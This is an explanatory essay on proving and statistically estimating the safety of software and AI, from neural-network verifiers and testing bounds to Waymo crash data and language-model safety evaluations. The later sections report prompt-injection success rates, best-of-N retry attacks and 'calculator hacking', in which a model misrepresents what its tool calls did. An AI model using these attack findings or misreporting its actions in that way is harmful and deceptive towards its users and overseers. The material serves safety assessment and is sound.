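If the alarm threshold is 0.65, the calculation neither proves nor disproves the property. Its limits are too wide because it pairs the smallest sum with the largest difference, and no single input produces both. One remedy is to split the range of the larger input into 0.9 to 1.0 and 1.0 to 1.1, and repeat the calculation for each half. Both halves give an output of at least 0.7, which proves the property. Modern tools also track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which here would give the exact range, 0.8 to 1.2. Large networks may still need so many splits that the tool runs out of time.

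### What the tools can verify in 2026

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Eleven entered in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The table gives some results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN.

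| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The collision-avoidance networks show how quickly the tools have improved. Checking each property originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per property.

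The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. The image-generation networks are the largest in the table, but they have only five inputs, and each may vary only slightly. The competition also included problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Large language models have hundreds of billions, and their users can type almost anything.

Developers can make verification easier by training a network to have properties that the tools can prove, but this usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network, which sorts photographs into ten categories, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that 66% would keep their correct label when each pixel changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classified only 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

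Robustness to such changes is also much narrower than safety. A proof about pixel brightness does not cover fog or a sticker on a road sign. Text is even harder to cover. One set of problems in the competition concerns recognising when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers reworded each question in different ways, turned the versions into lists of numbers and drew the smallest box that contains them. A tool then has to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. A new wording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

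For the image-generation networks, the property to be proved is that a generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance. No formula can measure distance in a picture, so the researchers used another neural network to estimate it. The proof shows that the two networks agree, and both could be wrong about the distance.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic the output equals the input, so one can prove that any input between 1 and 3 gives an output of at least 1. But many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 8 apart near 100,000,000. The computer rounds the sum to 100,000,000 and the output is 0, so the proof does not hold for the network as it actually runs.

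Real networks seldom contain such large numbers, but running them produces millions of tiny rounding errors, which matter when an output is close to a limit. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed counterexamples to break the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, inputs had to respect the limits exactly. A tool earned full points for a counterexample whose output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but the organisers did not count it against a rival that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that the verdict in such borderline cases may depend on the software that runs the network.

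A tool can guard against rounding by widening its limits to include the possible errors. The makers of PyRAT, one such tool, say it handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors. The certificate still applies only to the kind of arithmetic the tool modelled, so a developer who moves the network to a different chip may have to check it again.

The verifiers also have faults. The organisers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. Agate had the most, at 955, largely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. The organisers include problems whose answers they already know, to catch tools that report false proofs. In the longer term, they hope to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

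### Certificates that rest on samples

For networks too large for these methods, randomised smoothing can provide a weaker certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the range of noisy copies, so the share of copies given each answer cannot change much either.

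Their theorem turns this idea into a distance. Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer for a noisy copy, and σ the strength of the noise. If p is more than one half, no change smaller than R can alter the vote, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p for a large network, so testers estimate it. Suppose the network labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph "stop sign". The testers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.989. With σ = 0.5, the certified distance is about 1.15, measured as the combined change across all pixels, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

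The certificate is therefore a proof with a statistical premise. The procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for an image, so if a developer certifies thousands of images, a few of the certificates may be false. The certificate covers only the voting system, so it doesn't apply if the developer saves time by classifying each image once without noise.

With this method, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as correctly classified within a distance of 0.5. Someone who prefers proof to statistics still has to decide whether such a certificate for a large network is worth more than a strict proof about a small one.

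Some tools in the verification competition also use sampling. Two of the 2026 tools can fall back on a statistical method that offers only probabilistic guarantees. Another, SobolBox, searches samples for the most extreme outputs and, if it finds no violation, reports that the property holds. Its developer calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox received two penalties on the image-generation problems, presumably because its search missed counterexamples that other tools found.

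### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending proof from properties such as robustness to the effects of AI systems on the world. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

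For a power grid, the world model might describe how electricity flows when operators open or close switches, and the specification might forbid overloading any line. An AI system would propose a switching schedule. If the verifier could not prove the schedule safe, a simpler controller would run the grid. Nobody would need to understand how the AI system chose the schedule, which is a major advantage when a system's reasoning is hard to inspect.

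The main objection is that "harm" has no adequate specification. The requirement for the shutdown system fits in one sentence, but whether an answer about chemistry is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. Formal definitions exist. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm by comparing an outcome with a default, roughly what the affected person could otherwise have expected. But somebody still has to choose the default and decide how bad each outcome is.

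With a simpler definition of harm, the hard part is the world model. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a case in which the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Deaths are easy to define, but proving that a chatbot stays below the limit would require a model of how its text affects the decisions of millions of users, and how many deaths those decisions cause. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs about the physical world can only be as good as our approximate models of it, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model well enough.

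Supporters reply that a specification could cover only the harms that almost everybody wants to prevent, rather than everything people value. They add that a world model can include a range of possibilities instead of being exact, and the guarantee holds as long as the truth lies within that range. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a safe fallback when the two diverge. Every other method of assurance, they argue, also relies on assumptions about the world, which often go unstated.

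These replies are strongest for narrow systems such as the power grid, where most of the model comes from physics and instruments can show when it is wrong. They are weaker for a general assistant. If the world model included everything a reader might do with an answer, almost any answer could lead to disaster, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. A less cautious model would let the verifier approve more, but safety would then depend on a judgement about how people are likely to behave.

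### AI systems that write proofs

AI systems in 2026 can write long machine-checked proofs, which removes much of the work that kept formal verification rare. They can also write verification tools. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months using the AI coding assistant Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 neural-network verification competition. In the main track it scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

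Even if proofs become easier to produce, they still need a specification. A mathematician who asks an AI system to prove a famous conjecture starts with a statement that mathematicians agree on, but an engineer usually has to write the statement and may leave something out, as the IronFleet developers did. If an AI system writes the specification as well as the program, a person still has to check that it describes what the users need.

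Some of that checking can be automated. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly disables pieces of a program and checks whether the verifier still accepts it. If the verifier does, the disabled piece was probably doing something useful that the specification did not require. When they ran the tool on three IronFleet functions, it needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average to expose the missing rule about duplicate requests. This worked only because the programmers had remembered to remove duplicates. The tool cannot find a requirement that is missing from both the specification and the program.

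## Failure rates from testing and operation

Running the real system can reveal a requirement that is missing from both the specification and the program. Suppose the specification of the shutdown program contains the typing error mentioned earlier, 550 degrees instead of 500. When testers heat the sensors of the installed system to 520 degrees, nothing happens, and they know that something is wrong. They may also discover that the signal stops before the valves have closed, or that a sensor lags by several seconds, even if nobody thought to write a requirement about either.

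Testers find such errors only if they judge each outcome by what the plant needs. If the test oracle takes its temperature limit from the faulty specification, it will accept a shutdown at 550 degrees as correct.

Tests can also support a claim about how often the system will fail in service, provided testers draw them at random from the operational profile. This profile describes the inputs and conditions the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Engineers hunting for bugs deliberately pick awkward inputs instead. They usually find more bugs that way, but they can't tell from their failure count how often users would run into those bugs.

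### The bound from a clean run

Safety-critical systems often pass every one of their final tests, so the most useful calculation is for a run with no failures. Let p be the probability that the system fails a randomly chosen test. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests with probability

(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. Testers pick a small number α, such as 0.05, and rule out every value of p that would have made their clean run less likely than α. The largest value they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − p)^n equals α, which gives

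p = 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ −ln(α)/n

The testers can then state, with confidence 1 − α, that the failure probability is at most this number. At 95% confidence, −ln(α) is about 3, so the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests. The same formula works for failures per hour if n is the number of hours and the failure rate is constant.

| Claim | Confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
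| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 95% | About 3,000 tests |
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 99% | About 4,600 tests |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 99% | About 46,000 tests |
| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 95% | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

The nuclear regulators' figure of 50,000 tests is the number in the third row, rounded up. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more tests.

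A confidence of 95% means that a system worse than the claim would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. If a supplier submitted a hundred systems worse than the claim, up to about five might pass.

Testers can allow for one failure, though they should decide this before they start. The first claim in the table then needs about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000. If the developers correct the fault that caused the failure, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the test count goes back to zero.

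### Rates too low to test

A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and every aircraft has many critical systems.

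Testing more copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make testing practical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for it to fail. The wait would be 114,155 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight computer.

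Faster testing works for systems that are idle between inputs. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a day in service, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. Faster testing suits the shutdown system much better, because years may pass between real demands and testers can simulate one in minutes. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, in *Software Reliability Evaluation*, recommends concentrating on inputs that should make such a system act, using a faster computer, and testing many copies with different data.

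Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible because computers have become much cheaper since 1993. The main doubt is now about the equipment that feeds in the simulated data and the oracle, which decides whether each test passed. Ten million tests without a failure are of little use if there is a one in a thousand chance that the oracle cannot recognise an important kind of failure.

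#### Debugging and duplication

Reliability growth models estimate how much a system improves as developers find and fix faults, by extrapolating from the lengthening intervals between failures. They work well for modest reliability targets, but further testing brings diminishing returns because it tends to reveal the most troublesome faults first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the expected time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures, and only 1/70 after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

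Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to each of six experimental programs to estimate how long it would take to reach the aircraft target. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Even to get these figures, they had to assume that every fix works and that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

Separate teams can also write three versions of a program, with the system using the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, the system is over 300 times less reliable than that. A year of testing would probably still show no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.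 To rule this out, they would have to test the whole system for as long as if it had only one version.

There is good reason to doubt that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, several versions can still be more reliable than one.

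A developer's record with earlier products isn't enough to show that a new one is ultra-reliable either. Littlewood and Strigini assume no prior knowledge of the development method and put the chance of success on the next project, after n successes in n projects, at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten products were ultra-reliable, that chance is 11/12. The new product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target, and few companies could show even that the first ten had met theirs.

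#### Even odds of another clean run

The bound limits the failure rate, but a pilot would rather know the chance that the system will survive the next flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with some belief about how plausible each failure rate is and revises it in the light of the tests. They model an assessor who knows almost nothing beforehand, in effect treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After a clean run of length t₀, the probability of a further clean run of length t is

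t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It has a 99% chance of lasting another 10 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. The chance of lasting another 1,000 hours is only even because the first 1,000 rule out very high failure rates but leave a rate of about one failure per 1,000 hours quite plausible, and a system with that rate would often fail in the next 1,000.

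An assessor who starts with better information can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of its strength then comes from that information. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000. To reach that conclusion, the assessor essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

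#### What engineers make of the limits

According to Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of about one in 1,000 hours to one in 10,000 hours. Demonstrating the lower rate with 95% confidence takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, or about four months with ten copies running at once. The aircraft requirement is 100,000 times stricter than that rate. Other engineers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, but they deny that they ever did. The rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget.

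Engineers disagree about what to do with this result. Some think that probabilities make no sense for design mistakes and that asking for them encourages self-deception. Others cite the same calculations to defend standards like DO-178C, which calls for good practice but not a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini find both responses unsatisfactory. They argue that if the evidence justifies only limited confidence in a flight control system, the public is better off knowing that, and that whether to fly the aircraft anyway is a question about acceptable risk.

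This seems right, but a certifier can't act on it. Their 1993 paper has a more practical suggestion, which is to design the rest of the system so that no computer has to be ultra-reliable. British nuclear guidance already took this approach. Under that guidance, nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

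### When the assumptions fail

The bound depends on four assumptions: the tests are independent, they follow the operational profile, somebody reliably recognises failures, and the system does not change. Each can be false without any sign in the test results.

**Independence.** Suppose the testers of the shutdown system record 30 temperature histories and make 100 slight variations of each, giving 3,000 tests. If the variations of a history nearly always pass or fail together, the testers learn little more than they would from 30 tests. Thirty tests without a failure support a failure probability of at most 9.5%, whereas 3,000 independent ones would support at most 0.1%.

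Test results can also depend on how long the system has been running. In February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. A small rounding error in the battery's timekeeping grew the longer the computer stayed on. After about 100 hours, the clock was off by a third of a second, enough to make the radar search the wrong place. A hundred one-hour tests with a restart before each would not have revealed the problem.

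Testing needs a reliable oracle, meaning a way to judge whether the system has failed. If the oracle notices only half of all failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one. If it never notices a certain kind of failure, the tests provide no evidence about that kind. Service records have the same weakness. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems warns that people under-report and misdiagnose failures, especially brief ones. On American roads, for example, the government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

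A system's long operating record mostly concerns versions that are no longer running. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can harm reliability. American telephone switches had reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year. Then, in January 1990, much of AT&T's long-distance network failed for about nine hours because of a mistake in a software update installed a few weeks earlier.

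**The operational profile.** The best-known failure of this assumption destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had reused the software of the inertial reference system, which works out the rocket's position and motion, from Ariane 4, where it had performed well for years. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the software tried to store a number related to that speed. The number exceeded the storage limit of 32,767, and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had already failed in the same way. The flight computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

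The calculation that failed on Ariane 5 was not needed after lift-off. Engineers had not protected it against very large values because the number involved could not get that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence about how the software would behave on that rocket's trajectory, but almost none about how it would behave on Ariane 5's. Long service can also make people complacent, as it did with Britain's Nimrod aircraft, but the Ariane 4 record would have misled even an alert engineer who did not compare the trajectories.

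The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software allows credit for software's service elsewhere only if its functions and the range and rate of its inputs can be shown to be the same as in the new application. It treats such service as equivalent to extra testing, not as evidence of good design. It also notes that protection systems may gather little experience because they spend most of their time waiting. For example, if a shutdown system has acted only twice in 20 years, its service is equivalent to two tests.

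### Self-driving cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The developer would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%.

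Test fleets of that time had driven far less than these distances. But Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, adjusted for where its cars drive most. The counts below are approximate, calculated from its published rates and differences.

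| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Waymo's rate of crashes causing any injury is based on 183 crashes, so its statistical uncertainty is about 15% in either direction, far smaller than the difference from human drivers. The relative uncertainty is far greater for serious crashes, because there were only three. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over the same distance, but even nine is less than a sixth of the human figure.

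The mileage cannot show by itself that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, although the fall in serious injuries makes it likely. If nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo, 271.3 million miles would support a rate of at most 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as Kalra and Paddock's human average. However, in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Waymo was hardly to blame, but its comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the upper bound rises to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and each further death raises it more. The human average is also only a rough standard for city taxis, because it includes highways and country roads.

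Results for a single city can look more impressive than they are. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and would have a 15% chance of having none.

#### How well the assumptions hold on the road

Waymo has to adjust the human figures for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without the 32% adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, which probably favours the human drivers. But it leaves one of its own crashes out of the serious category if it cannot get the police report in time, and one or two missing crashes would matter when the total is three.

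In *Rise of the machines*, an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), researchers read descriptions of crashes involving highly automated cars, including Waymo's, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The close agreement on injuries is reassuring because the researchers did not work for Waymo, though both studies relied on crash descriptions that the company had supplied.

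The operational profile is harder to match. Waymo's cities have almost no snow, so its record provides no evidence about driving in snow. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were also driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty car has no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. This could account for part of the difference in injuries, but not for the 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians.

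The assumption that the system stays unchanged is the least realistic, because Waymo keeps releasing new software. Its fleet now drives 4 million miles a week, so Waymo would have to freeze the software for well over a year to collect 275 million miles on one version. Fleet data also become available only after the cars are on the road. Waymo therefore uses crash statistics to check safety after release, and a safety case to decide whether each release is ready.

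### When a test result is stronger than a proof

A statistical result is stronger evidence than a proof when the required failure rate is high enough to check by testing, the tests use the real system in realistic conditions, and the proof depends on a specification or model that could easily be wrong.

Suppose the plant needs a shutdown system that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. One team has the proof described earlier, which assumes idealised sensors. Another team has heated the real sensors in 3,000 ways, based on what engineers know about accidents at this plant, and checked each time that the valves closed before any damage could occur. If there is a one in fifty chance that a slow sensor would delay the shutdown too long, the proof cannot support the claim. The tests include the effects of that delay, the wiring, the valves and anything else that nobody thought to model.

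Knowing how often such models fail would help, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without those figures, an assessor who puts the chance that a proved property is false below one in 1,000 would be relying on judgement for that number, whereas the testers got theirs by counting.

If the target were one failure in a billion demands, the 3,000 tests would be almost irrelevant, and so would 3 million. The assessor would have to rely mainly on the proof and any evidence for its assumptions.

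## Statistical evidence from tests of AI models

An assessor of an AI model can seldom rely on proof, because nobody has written a full specification of how the model should behave. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that developers train large models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what the models can do. Testers also cannot list every possible input, because users can type almost anything. Even the same input can produce different outputs. A language model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. But testers can try many prompts and count the bad answers.

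Developers often report these counts as if they were exact measurements. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, warns that scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 prompts about dangerous subjects and get no harmful answers. The zero-failure bound then puts the true rate of harmful answers at no more than about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If users send ten million similar prompts a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 harmful answers a day. To lower the upper limit to one harmful answer a day, testers would need 30 million prompts without a harmful answer.

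Published results can rest on much smaller samples. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's model Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser-based test scenarios. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%.

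### Prompts that pass or fail together

Test sets often contain groups of related prompts, such as several wordings of one request. Like slight variations of one temperature history, these prompts are not independent of each other.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to correct for this. Let s̄ be the share of n prompts that get a harmful answer. If the prompts are independent, the standard error, which measures how much s̄ would vary from one random set of prompts to another, is

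SE = √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE. For grouped prompts, the standard error becomes

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Here s_i is 1 if prompt i gets a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every pair of different prompts from the same group, counted in both orders. When prompts in a group tend to get the same result, the products are mostly positive and the interval widens.

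Suppose the 1,000 prompts consist of 50 requests in 20 wordings each, and 10% of the prompts get a harmful answer. The first formula gives an interval from about 8% to 12%. If all the wordings of a request always get the same result, the corrected interval runs from about 2% to 18%, as if the testers had sent only 50 prompts.

The correction can be large. Miller analysed one reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and its corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. The ratio was 1.88 for a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test.

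Neither formula works for a clean run, because both give a standard error of zero when s̄ is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and gives a 20-question benchmark as an example. Passing all 20 questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. For a clean run on grouped prompts, a cautious tester can apply the zero-failure bound to the number of groups.

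Testers can also send each prompt several times, but repeats can't replace new prompts. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, and having the model answer each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third. Further repeats can't bring the total reduction above two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

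### Real users and changing systems

A bound from a test set applies to users only if the test prompts match the operational profile, and small differences in wording can greatly change how often a model answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, would answer one of the original requests harmfully about once in 8 million tries, but would answer one rewording of it harmfully 28% of the time.

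Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing on what users have typed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic.

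The forecasts were better at predicting change than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. However, the forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model, and little from changes in what users typed.

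The surrounding software can also determine whether an attack works. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. The lack of successful attacks in the coding environment would therefore be poor evidence that the model resists them when it operates a graphical interface.

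A developer may also change the model or its instructions after the test. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions. Companies that build products on another company's model have even less control, since the supplier may update it without telling them.

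### Attackers who choose and retry

Random tests are a poor guide to what an attacker will achieve, because attackers look for the prompts that work. After 6,000 attempted attacks on an AI assistant failed, Willison (2026) warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. The 6,000 failures would limit the success rate to 0.05% only if the attempts were a random sample of attacks. They were instead limited to the methods that the participants thought of, and a better method could succeed every time.

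Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

The formula can mislead if p is an average over many different targets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong prompt injections in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares these rates with the formula's results and with a hypothetical case in which half the targets are immune and each attempt on the others succeeds 9.4% of the time.

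| Attempts | Measured success | Formula with p = 4.7% | Half the targets immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 31% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 50% |

Attackers soon break the easy targets, and further attempts on the hard ones rarely succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains this pattern mathematically. The chance that every attempt on a single target has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over targets that differ widely in difficulty can shrink much more slowly, as a power law.

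A tester who wants to predict the result of many attempts therefore needs to estimate how much the targets vary. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this from 100 attempts per target. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The paper also reports that an attack that does better than another on the first attempt may do worse after 15, so a single-attempt test can rank threats in the wrong order.

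### Selecting and training for a pass

A pass is weaker evidence if the developer kept trying until some version of the model passed. Suppose every version gives harmful answers to 0.3% of prompts, and a version passes if it gives no harmful answers to 1,000 random prompts. Each version then has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tests 20 versions on separate sets of prompts, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck and can be released. An assessor who sees only the successful test would wrongly conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.3%.

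Test results are weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model on the test prompts. If a developer finds 30 harmful answers and trains the model until it answers those 30 prompts safely, a second run on the same 1,000 prompts may produce no harmful answers even if similar prompts still do. Developers can keep some prompts out of training and model selection, but those prompts become less useful as an independent check each time developers use the results to choose a new version.

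### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Testers can learn something about rare behaviour from prompts that have not yet caused it, because a prompt that produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each test prompt and use the highest values to predict the highest chance among many more prompts.

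To do this, they convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that these points should lie roughly on a straight line. The researchers extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 prompts the tenth-highest p is 1 in 10,000 and the highest is 1 in 100. The tenth-highest is roughly the highest we would expect among 100 prompts, so using ten times as many prompts has halved the number of zeros from four to two. If this pattern continues, the highest p will be about 1 in 10 among 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 3 among 100,000. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts might well have seen nothing wrong.

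When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Their method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time across their misuse tests, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

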